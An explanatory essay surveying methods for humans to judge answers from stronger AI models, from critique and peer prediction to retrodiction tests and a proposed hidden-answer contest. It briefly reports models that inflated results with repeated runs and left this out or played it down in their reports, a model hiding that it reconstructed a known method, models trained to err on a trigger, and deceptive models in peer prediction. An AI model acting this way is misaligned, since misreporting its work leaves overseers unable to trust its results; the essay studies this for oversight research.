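Critique is simpler than debate. One model answers, another looks for faults, and the judge decides whether to accept the answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. But critics also invent faults, so the judge has to check their criticisms.

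Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps. In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model was both author and critic, and the weaker one was the judge. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer.

The critic helped in three of the five pairs, raising the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points, while rejecting hardly any more right ones. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

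In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Judges also did less of their own checking after a critic spoke and treated its criticism as testimony. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks its claims. They caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

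A non-expert working with a strong model would easily meet the first condition but often not the second. A critic of a computer program can supply an input that makes it fail, and anyone can check this by running the program. But a critic of a string theory derivation might say that the formula gives the wrong area for the black hole's horizon, and the chemist could test that only by asking another model.

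Telling people what to check may not be enough. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, people checked GPT-4's answers online, and half of them also received its suggestions for what to look up, most important first. Specialists thought that whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one suggestion was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Yet people with the suggestions scored 73%, and people without them scored 74%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

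### Rejecting an answer for the right reason

A judge may get full credit for rejecting a wrong answer even if the reason was a harmless step that looked odd. To find out how often this happens, researchers need to know where each error is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five sets of worked solutions with the errors marked, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban.

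The science set contains 191 questions from GPQA Diamond, each with a correct solution and a flawed one. According to a longer version of the paper, specialists (most with doctorates) edited GPT-4 drafts. They were told to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the web. Each flawed solution also had to have a clear first error, so that other specialists would agree on where it went wrong.

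Models then had to sort the solutions into correct and flawed, and name the first error in each flawed one. The best model at naming errors found the right one in 69% of the flawed GPQA solutions. A perfect score was probably impossible, because even o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, matched the specialists only 79% of the time when it could also see the correct solution. On a set of university-level problems, mostly in mathematics and related fields, the corresponding figures were 87% and 91%.

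GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at separating correct GPQA solutions from incorrect ones, but it was worse at identifying the error. A participant who relied on GPT-4o would therefore have received more warnings that correctly flagged a wrong answer but misidentified the error. The sorting scores alone don't show this difference in the models' usefulness as critics.

Such warnings are hard to notice. One of the programming sets consists of arguments that reach the right conclusion about a program through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40% of these arguments, and human programmers did so in 26%, although the programmers often disagreed about what the fault was.

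No human judges took the GPQA test, so a good next experiment would be to run it with people. Participants from another field would read solutions, half of them flawed, with or without a model's critique, and name the first wrong step in any they rejected. Suppose a participant rejects 80 of 100 flawed solutions and correctly identifies the first wrong step in 30 of them. If each solution has eight steps, guessing would identify about 10, so the participant found some real errors. But the other 50 rejections were based on something else, and the participant might not reject solutions with a different kind of error. The specialists also planted these flaws, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with mistakes that models make on their own.

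### Cross-examination

Participants who can't check a model's answer can look for contradictions by rephrasing the question, asking about each option separately or starting a new conversation. This assumes that a wrong answer will contradict something else the model says.

This way of questioning often works with weak models, and it helped many of the participants who overcame GPT-3.5's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's approach on 72 new questions. One participant's method raised the model's accuracy from 75% to 85%. The researchers suspect that the long exchanges gave the model more room to reconsider. If so, the method improved the model's reasoning more than people's ability to judge it.

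A false belief that fits with the model's other beliefs will survive this kind of questioning. Suppose a model believes that the black-hole entropy from the first section is 4π√(N₁N₅n) instead of 2π√(N₁N₅n). If the chemist asks what happens when one charge doubles, the model correctly answers that the entropy grows by a factor of √2, because both formulas give that factor. If the chemist asks for the entropy when every charge is 1, the model answers 4π, which is wrong but consistent with its false formula.

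To expose the mistake, the chemist needs a question whose answer doesn't depend on the faulty formula. The entropy also equals a quarter of the horizon's area, in suitable units. If the model works out the area from the equations of gravity, the result will disagree with its formula by a factor of two. A chemist is unlikely to know this relation, but could ask the model for a second way to derive the answer and have it carry out that derivation in a separate conversation.

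Asking the model the same question a hundred times will expose careless slips, which change from one reply to the next, but it won't expose a stable false belief, because the model will give the same wrong answer every time.

#### Letting models predict each other

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a less obvious kind of consistency, called peer prediction. Slides from a talk on the paper introduce it with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The answer is four, because travelling around the circle adds a turn, but most people say three, the ratio of the radii. The puzzle appeared in the 1982 SAT, the American college entrance exam, and the exam's answer was wrong.

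Suppose Alice says four and Bob says three, and each also guesses the other's answer. Alice knows the common mistake, so she guesses that Bob will say three. Bob thinks three is obvious, so he guesses that Alice will say it too. Only Alice guesses correctly, which suggests that she knows more. Someone who can't solve the puzzle can still draw this conclusion.

The version for AI models doesn't require them to guess. A small model estimates the probability of Bob's reply, reads Alice's reply and estimates again. Alice's score rises by

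log P(Bob's reply, given Alice's reply) − log P(Bob's reply).

If the probability rises from 10% to 40%, Alice gains log 4, or about 1.4. The procedure repeats this for every pair of replies and adds up the scores, without ever using the right answer.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on about 37,000 questions in 85 subjects. In mathematics and physics, a model's average score on a topic closely tracked its accuracy, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.75. In the humanities, the two were almost unrelated. Training on the scores also helped an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to deceive regain most of its lost accuracy, even though the model making the predictions was about 60 times smaller.

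The scores were much less useful for telling whether a single reply was right, which is what a participant with one question needs to know. Their correlation with the correctness of individual replies was at most 0.19. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but a 7-billion-parameter model that simply judged the replies reached 0.24.

The mathematical guarantee also covers only honesty, which here means reporting what the model believes. If all the models share the same starting assumptions, none can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. But if ten models have all learned the 4π formula, they will report it honestly, predict each other well and earn high scores. The scores can fail with dishonest models too. In one test with four models, the deceptive ones scored higher when they made up at least half the group, although a smaller predicting model did better.

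Another weakness, according to the slides, is that peer prediction gives a model no reason to reveal information that no other model has, because that information doesn't help anyone predict the other replies. Peer prediction may therefore work worst for the rarest knowledge, which people would most want to draw out.

### Specialists who can rule out one option

Sometimes nobody can answer a question, but several people can each say that the answer does not lie in their field. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give the example of a cardiologist who can't identify a patient's disease but is sure it isn't a heart disease. They show how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial judgments:

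1. Write multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different speciality.
2. For each question, pick one option at random and ask the specialist in that field whether it is the answer.
3. Collect the questions on which the specialist says no, and count how often the model avoided the option that the specialist ruled out.

If q is that share and each question has K options, the estimated accuracy is

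(K − 1)q − (K − 2),

which is 3q − 2 for four options. Suppose specialists rule out one option on each of 200 questions, and the model had chosen that option on 20 of them. Then q is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 70%. The reasoning is simple. Each question has three wrong options, and the specialist ruled out one of them at random, so about a third of the model's wrong answers should match it. Matches on 10% of the questions therefore imply wrong answers on about 30%.

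Partial judgments make the estimate less precise. In this example, its standard error is 6.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 if the researchers had known the right answer to all 200 questions. Matching that precision would take about 770 partial judgments. The estimate is also sensitive to specialists' mistakes. If they wrongly rule out the correct option on 2% of the questions, the estimate falls from 70% to about 66%.

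Yin and colleagues tried the method on GPQA with a small OpenAI model that scored 59.5% on the full set. Estimates from 120 partial judgments averaged 59%, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. They generated the judgments from the answer key instead of asking specialists, so the experiment confirms the formula but can't show how reliably specialists rule out answers. A hidden-answer test could measure that, because researchers could check every "no" against the key.

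Many scientific questions don't divide up this way. For example, all four options for a black hole's entropy would belong to string theory, so no specialist in another field could rule one out. The method suits questions about causes better, such as whether a reaction failed because of the catalyst, the solvent, the light source or an impurity. Even then, it estimates how often the model is right without showing which answers to believe.

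### Looking inside the model, or retraining it

All the methods so far rely on what models write. Friedl and colleagues' theorem on honesty covers only feedback on behaviour, which is one reason to try methods that use a model's internal computation.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's internal activity, such as whether a statement is true. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained probes on prompts without Bob and tested them on prompts with Bob, where the models' written answers were unreliable.

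The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, measured by how well it ranked true statements above false ones, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. The models therefore still contained usable information about the truth when their written answers were wrong. But the researchers had created these errors by training the models to answer wrongly in an easily recognisable context. If the 4π formula is a model's best answer rather than a trained error, the model may contain no record of 2π for a probe to find.

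Researchers could enter probes in a hidden-answer contest by training them on questions whose answers participants can check, then scoring them on the questions whose answers are hidden. Probes require access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models unless the developer cooperates.

#### Learning from weak labels

In plain weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. Burns and colleagues improved on this by also rewarding the stronger model for staying confident when it disagreed with the weaker one. With this change, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, although the weaker model was only about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 still did worse than it could when trained on correct labels.

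In a version for people, participants would label practice questions, and developers would train a copy of the model on those labels and score it on the hidden answers. Participants' mistakes may be harder to overcome than a small model's. If every chemist prefers orderly derivations with a firm tone, the labels will consistently reflect that preference, and a strong model can easily learn it. The trained model may also give better answers without helping anyone tell which are right, so researchers should still ask participants which ones they would accept.

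#### Learning without labels

Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues searched a model's internal activity for a pattern that took opposite values for a statement and its negation. Truth has this property, but so do many other features. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues added a fictional character's opinion to the prompts, and the method often detected that opinion instead of the truth.

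*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces an algorithm that searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. It performed as well as training on correct labels, both at checking school mathematics and on questions about common misconceptions. It failed when the intended labels reflected something that didn't stand out to the model, such as an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun.

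Language models already have a concept of correctness in school mathematics. On a research question, however, the most coherent set of labels might reflect what textbooks say or what experts would believe, rather than what is correct. A method that looks for coherence would accept wrong labels that fit together, just as cross-examination would miss consistent falsehoods. Researchers could detect this by checking the labels against hidden answers, especially on questions where the experts' result surprised others in the field.

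### Few people, and little research-level science

Most of this evidence comes from models judging other models, and much of it has little to do with science:

| Method and source | Questions | Who judged or supervised |
|---|---|---|
| **Debate** (Carro and colleagues) | Facts about science and technology | People; also weaker models |
| **Critique** (Elasky and colleagues) | Programming and visual puzzles | Weaker models |
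| **Suggestions for checking** (Recchia and colleagues) | Law, surgery and Lojban | People |
| **Naming the error** (*FindTheFlaws*) | GPQA and university-level problems, among others | Models on the science questions |
| **Peer prediction** (Qiu and colleagues) | Exam questions in many subjects, including the sciences | Small models |
| **Partial judgments** (Yin and colleagues) | GPQA, medicine and finance, among others | Nobody; the answer key supplied the judgments |
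| **Probes** (Mallen and colleagues) | Arithmetic and simple facts, among others | Nobody; correct labels trained the probes |
| **Weak-to-strong training** (Burns and colleagues) | Language tasks and chess puzzles, among others | Weaker models |
| **Unsupervised elicitation** (Wen and colleagues) | School mathematics and common misconceptions, among others | Nobody |

GPQA has the hardest science questions in the table, but no people judged answers to them in these experiments. No one has tested any of the methods on unpublished research results with participants from another field.

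Models are tempting substitutes for people because they are cheap. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 judgments from models and 507 from people. Radhakrishnan suggested making the substitution fairer by letting the weaker model learn from some correct answers, so that it can stand in for a competent human, while giving the stronger model none.

The choice of judge can change which method looks best. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

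It would make sense to use models to find faults in the procedure and people to choose the winning method. A first contest could compare ordinary chat, a single critique and a full debate on the same 100 hidden answers. With the group size and pay assumed in the previous section, participants' time would cost about $204,000.

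## Retrodiction: asking for results already found

Retrodiction means asking for a result that somebody has already found, using only information that does not contain it. It lets researchers test whether a model can produce a new idea, because they already know which idea was right. They have tried to keep that idea from the model by asking about unpublished findings, by training models only on old text, and by telling modern models to ignore what they have read. It also matters whether the person asking knows the answer, though this is easier to overlook.

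### Unpublished findings

#### How tailless viruses spread

Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, normally inject their DNA through a tail. Some mobile pieces of DNA, called cf-PICIs, build a virus shell but no tail, yet they still spread between species of bacteria. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, asked Google's AI co-scientist how this could happen. The co-scientist uses language models to generate and rank hypotheses.

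The biologists on the team, led by José Penadés and Tiago Costa, had already found, in work that began in 2015, that the shells take tails from many different phages, which lets them enter many kinds of bacteria. The result had not been published because a patent was pending, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). The co-scientist took two days, and its top-ranked hypothesis matched the result.

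Critics objected that much of the answer was already public. In 2023, Penadés's team had published a paper on how these elements take phage tails, and the system had that paper to work from. The team thought at the time that an element could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell, but later found that elements also pick up tails floating outside cells. The co-scientist may have succeeded because it overlooked the supposed limit that had held the biologists back. Penadés agreed that all the pieces were already published and said that the system had put them together.

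One reply is that new hypotheses often combine known facts, and that specialists had the same facts for years without combining them. This seems right, but the biologists' ten years included the experiments that confirmed the mechanism, so comparing them with the system's two days is misleading. The case shows that the system could take the last step from a published idea to an unpublished one. It is weaker evidence that the system could have found the unpublished idea without the 2023 paper.

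Researchers could measure how much the paper helped by asking a model the question many times, with and without the paper. They would need a model trained before 2023, since a newer model's training data may include the paper.

The case also can't show whether an outsider would have known which hypothesis to believe. Gottweis and colleagues assessed the system's five highest-ranked hypotheses, and some besides the correct one opened new lines of research in their laboratories. A participant who didn't know the result would have seen five respectable ideas. Researchers could give participants such a list in random order and ask which idea is right. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Picking the system's top-ranked hypothesis would have succeeded here, but one question isn't enough to tell how often its ranking is right.

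#### Reinventing a training method

Researchers can also test whether a model's idea works as well as the hidden one, rather than whether it resembles it. Owen and Bye (2026) describe such a test by Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique that beat a strong existing one for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's abilities and behaviour. The comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

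Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after correcting for the slowdown and excluding improvements that violated the spirit of the task. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

The models' own reports gave a different impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A participant who didn't understand the method could still guard against this by asking how many runs there were and then having the winning version run again.

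Newer models had probably read about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Its report did not mention SDPO, although it had searched the code it was working on for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the original paper, but none of these attempts matched the paper's score.

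These extra runs help explain the first result, because a model can fail this kind of test either by lacking the idea or by being unable to make it work. Researchers who ask for a working method should therefore also test the model with the paper provided. If the model achieves 60% of the gain with the paper and 15% without it, lacking the idea accounts for at most 45 points of the 85-point shortfall.

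#### Repeating a whole research project

A research paper can also be the hidden answer, although scoring then takes more than a simple answer key. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Each paper's authors wrote its research question without hinting at promising approaches, then reviewed what an AI agent produced.

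The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and full access to the web. It did all the engineering without help, but the authors scored its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way.

The agents proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. In the personas project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. One of the authors, Viet Nguyen, called the other paper's conclusion a "proof by example" because the agent had tried a few signals and decided that no useful ones existed.

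This is a problem for participants because a model can also mislead them about what does not work. Someone supervising the personas project without knowing its result would have seen a sensible hypothesis, an experiment and an honestly reported negative finding. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. The supervisor could have objected only by knowing that the experiment was too small to settle the question.

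Asking for criticism did not solve this. The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later considered fatal, but listed them among numerous minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviewer may have recognised bad work, or it may reject everything. Researchers could test this by giving it the human authors' drafts, mixed with the agents' papers.

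The human authors knew that an AI system had written the papers they reviewed, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues chose them as reviewers anyway because ordinary peer review is unreliable. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers to a conference and report only the accepted ones.

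*Into the Unknown* (2026), a later benchmark, gives the agent a research direction that comes from the original paper's author. This makes failures easier to interpret, because a weak result can't come from a poor choice of topic, and it is useful for testing whether agents can carry out research. As a retrodiction test, it reveals more to the agent, because an author who has finished the work knows which directions were worth pursuing.

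### Models trained only on old text

Unpublished findings are scarce, but thousands of past discoveries could be used instead, because a model trained only on text from before a discovery could not have read about it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

A proposal from May 2026, the Einstein Test, turns this idea into a procedure:

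1. Developers submit the design of their AI system and how they train it.
2. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough and collects the knowledge available before it. The system may learn from nothing else.
3. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time faced. For special relativity, they might ask the system to explain the behaviour of light.
4. Experts act as research assistants. If the system requests an experiment that was possible at the time, they supply the result.
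5. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or better.

Nobody has built a strong model this way, but several teams have trained smaller ones. Michael Hla trained GPT-1900 on text from before 1900. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from books in Harvard's library. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained talkie, the largest of the three, on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931.

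Luo and colleagues compared the three models on grade-school science questions and on historical events that the models should have known about:

| | GPT-1900 | TypewriterLM | talkie |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parameters** | 3.3 billion | 7.2 billion | 13 billion |
| **Training text ends** | 1900 | 1913 | 1930 |
| **Easier science questions answered correctly** | 37% | 43% | 56% |
| **Events before the cutoff recalled, with the year** | 6% | 6% | 35% |
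| **Relativity still to discover** | Special and general | General | Neither |

The last row follows from the dates. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, so the largest model can't be tested on it, though it is the discovery people most often propose. Levine and colleagues suggest later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They raise the question of relativity but don't report trying to answer it. The science questions in Luo and colleagues' comparison are for schoolchildren.

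Qwen3-4B, a modern model with only 4 billion parameters, got 77% on the same science questions, where random guessing would get about 25%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the old-text models, which have trouble with modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in nineteenth-century prose, Qwen3-4B was still well ahead, though its score fell from 66% to 54% while TypewriterLM's rose from 36% to 40%.

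#### How later text gets in

In their own tests, Levine and colleagues found that later information had leaked into talkie, although they describe models like it as free of contamination "by construction". One version named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed several of his laws. The current version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can enter the training data through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Modern software for reading scanned pages can also insert modern facts.

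Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to library records. A catalogue may date a journal by its first issue, so volumes printed decades later can pass a filter for pre-1914 works. This is how the model learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

Modern models can also influence the result when developers use them to teach a model trained on old text to converse. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's replies and to chat with it, and one early version spoke in lists after this training. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent such effects by accepting only training answers whose words, apart from common ones such as "the", came from a historical passage.

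Leaks seem rare, but the tests would miss many of them. TypewriterLM correctly described and dated only one of the 1,168 events after its cutoff. But it recalled only 6% of the events before its cutoff, which its books must have covered much better. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, one success suggests that about 16 later events are in its training text. A list of historical events also can't show whether the text includes a physics lecture from the 1920s, the leak that would matter most.

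#### Why a small model's failure means little

If one of these models failed to discover general relativity, the most likely reason would be that it is too weak. Levine and colleagues gave models like talkie some example computer programs and asked them to write new ones. All the correct answers were single-line programs or small changes to the examples. A model at that level won't derive a theory of gravity, however much its training text contains.

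More text would help, but the supply is limited and much of it is of poor quality. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages was only 30% as efficient as training on transcriptions made by people. They estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Far stronger models still have trouble with research problems.

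A success would also be doubtful, because a single later textbook left in the training data could explain it. The procedure could become convincing if developers trained much larger models and showed that they had removed later science as well as later politics. For now, neither a success nor a failure would show much about what modern models can discover.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

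It would be much cheaper to tell a modern model to use only what people knew before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They told the models to rely only on knowledge from before January 2023. Of the questions, 201 were settled before every model's training cutoff and the other 276 after all the cutoffs. If the models could follow the instruction, they should have done equally well on both groups.

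The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The models did better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups.

Two checks suggest that the older questions were not simply easier. Human forecasters' early predictions scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a gap of 0.011, while the models' average gap was at least 0.064 with the instruction in place. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from late 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but mostly before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although DeepSeek was slightly worse on questions that neither could have known about.

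#### Why the instruction does not work

The instruction doesn't remove the knowledge, because language models don't store facts by date in a form they can switch off on request. Knowing the outcome can also influence which arguments a model treats as important, even if it never mentions that outcome.

Sometimes the leak is obvious. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the expansion. Both did so only in 2023, after the cutoff date for the information the model was supposed to use.

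Other leaks leave no trace in the model's written reasoning. A Gemini model estimated the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024. Its reasoning described such ceasefires as rare and suggested 10–20% as a starting point, but its final answer was 4%. No ceasefire happened, and a reader can't tell from the argument whether the low figure came from good judgment or knowledge of the outcome.

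Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not fix the problem either. Among explanations written by models trained to reason at length, 98.8% passed a check for mentions of later events. But these models had a larger gap between older and newer questions than the other models did (0.097 compared with 0.067), so participants who read the reasoning for signs of cheating would have trusted the wrong models.

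These questions were about business, politics and other public events, not science. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because famous events appear so often in training data that they are harder to ignore. If science follows the same pattern, a model may ignore an obscure reaction yield fairly well, but not relativity. Researchers would still need unseen questions to measure how well it had ignored the yield, and they could use those questions for the test instead.

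### Checking predictions against later papers

Researchers can also have a model read the literature up to a certain date and predict what scientists will find next, then check its predictions against later papers. This is called a backtest. SciPredict did something similar with the outcomes of single experiments, but a backtest can let the model choose what to predict, which makes the score hard to interpret.

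Suppose a model makes 60 predictions about astrophysics and later papers confirm 11 of them, or 18%. Whether that is impressive depends on how hard the predictions were. A prediction that a new telescope will find more distant galaxies is almost certain to come true, while a correct prediction of an unseen planet's mass would be remarkable. To interpret the 18%, researchers need a base rate, meaning the share of predictions that would come true without special insight.

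They could estimate it in several ways:

- **Predictions without the papers.** The same model makes 60 predictions from a list of topics alone. If 10 come true, reading the literature added almost nothing.
- **Predictions by people.** Astrophysicists make predictions from the same papers, provided they have not read the later ones. This is hard to arrange for old papers, since specialists keep up with their field.
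- **Opposite predictions.** For each prediction that a quantity will rise, graders also look for evidence that it fell. Vague predictions will often find support in both directions.

The graders should not know where a prediction came from. They also need to separate predictions that later work contradicted from those that nobody tested. If later papers tested only 20 of the 60, a score of 11 would mean that 55% of the tested predictions were right.

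Even with a base rate, 60 predictions are too few. The true success rate behind 11 confirmations could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 30%. If six of 60 control predictions also came true, the difference of 8 percentage points could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a difference between 10% and 18% would take about 290 predictions in each group.

### When the questioner knows the answer

Even if somebody trained a strong model on clean text from before 1905, anyone qualified to question it about light and motion would already know special relativity. They could steer the model towards the answer without meaning to.

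They might begin by choosing the problem. Physicists of the time worried about many things, most of which did not lead to relativity. A questioner who asks what would follow if everyone measured the same speed of light has already picked out the crucial assumption. The Einstein Test's proposers warn against giving the system a "guiding hand". But the experts who supply its data would also have to decide which experiments were possible at the time, knowing which results would help.

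Follow-up questions give the questioner more chances to steer the model toward the known result. Suppose a model must choose between two approaches at five points, and only one sequence of choices leads to the discovery. If it picks at random each time, it will succeed 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If the questioner shows slightly more interest in the right approach, so that the model picks it 80% of the time, the success rate rises to 33% (0.8⁵). Nobody has told the model anything about the theory, and each remark in the transcript would look harmless.

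A questioner who already knows the answer also has the advantage of knowing when to stop. If a model gives the right answer in one attempt out of ten, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of producing it at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). The questioner will recognise it and report a discovery, but a participant who doesn't know the answer won't know which of the 20 replies to believe.

History also makes bold ideas look safer than they were. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune after Urbain Le Verrier had calculated its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Le Verrier later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan does not exist, and general relativity turned out to be the explanation. A test made up only of famous successes would reward a model for proposing new planets without showing whether it could tell when a new planet is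 the right explanation.

Researchers could look for old results that participants have never heard of. This would reduce the steering, but a search engine could still find the answers, and a modern model may have been trained on them. Models trained only on old text may not have been, but they are too weak to be worth questioning. Results that scientists have finished but not released are the only practical kind that are both absent from the model's training data and unknown to the participant.

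Using an unpublished result is not enough for a sound test if the people asking the question already know the answer. In the co-scientist case, the model had not seen the finding, but the people who asked the question had made it. They told the system in their question that the elements spread between species and that there was a mechanism to find. This was probably fair background, but only people who didn't know the answer could have worded the question without being influenced by it.

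### A test with ignorant participants and fixed prompts

A better version of the co-scientist test would separate the people who know the answers from the people who ask the questions. It could work like this:

1. **Collect finished results.** Sixty research groups in mathematics, physics and chemistry each contribute a result they have not released. They record the answer, the rules for matching it, and the ideas they tried and ruled out. Results that are waiting for a patent are a natural source.
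2. **Have somebody else write the question.** The contributors list what was known when they began. A scientist in the same field who has not heard the result turns this list into a question. Another tries to guess the answer from the wording alone, and the writer removes any clues that person finds.
3. **Include some failures.** About a third of the questions ask whether a promising idea worked when it did not. A participant who believes every bold hypothesis will get these wrong.
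4. **Use the same prompts for every question.** Participants from other fields first ask the model for five possible answers. In a separate conversation for each answer, they ask for the strongest evidence against it and for a published finding that it would contradict. They look up those findings, choose an answer and state how likely it is to be right.
5. **Score without knowing the source.** Graders see each answer without learning who questioned the model or how.

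Fixed prompts stop people from steering the model, but they also rule out useful follow-up questions. A second group of participants who don't know the answer should therefore question the model freely. They can't lead it to the answer, so any advantage over the fixed prompts would come from better questioning.

The contributors could then question the model about their own results, with instructions not to reveal anything. Their conclusions would not count, because they already know the answers, but researchers could compare the model's last answer under each kind of questioning. If the model was right 40% of the time with fixed prompts, 42% with free questions from participants and 62% with questions from contributors, about 20 points would come from the questioner knowing the answer. Researchers could use that figure to judge how much to discount other demonstrations in which the questioner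 knew the answer.

Three participants in each of the two groups would attempt each question, with an hour for each attempt. At $100 an hour, the participants' time would cost $36,000. If the benefit of free questioning varies between questions as much as the earlier calculations assumed, the test could reliably detect a difference of about 17 points. Detecting smaller differences would require more results, which are harder to get than participants.

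The researchers would also have to work quickly. They should choose the model before collecting the results and finish all the sessions before any contributor publishes. Epoch AI's test shows how little time there can be, since newer models had learned about SDPO before Epoch AI's report came out.

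## From known answers to questions nobody can answer

People most need a good method for questioning a model when nobody knows the answer, but then they have no known answer to test the method against. Researchers can argue that a method that works on questions with hidden answers will also work on questions nobody can answer, or they can look for ways to check an answer without an expert who already knows it.

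### The argument for transfer

The argument builds on the string theory proposal. Researchers test the exact model they intend to use, in fields similar to the one they care about in difficulty and other ways. The method then has to carry over from one field to another, but not from easy questions to hard ones.

Radhakrishnan expected a step between close fields, such as cryptography and another branch of computer science, to be easier than a step from easy questions to hard ones. A step from cryptography to population ethics, the part of philosophy that compares futures containing different people, would probably be harder than the step from easy questions to hard ones.

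Researchers also need to test the method in fields they didn't use to choose it. With five fields, they could pick the method that does best in four, test it in the fifth, and repeat this until they have left out each field once.

### What five wins would show

If a method is only as good as ordinary chat, each comparison between them is like a coin toss, and the method has a one-in-32 chance (0.5⁵) of winning in all five fields. If researchers try ten such methods, the chance that at least one wins in all five is 27%, assuming the methods' results are independent.

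Five related fields also provide less evidence than five unrelated ones. String theory and general relativity share much of their mathematics, and the same model may behave similarly in both. If results are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two fields, a useless method has a one-in-six chance of winning all five. Winning all five is then about as convincing as winning two or three unrelated fields.

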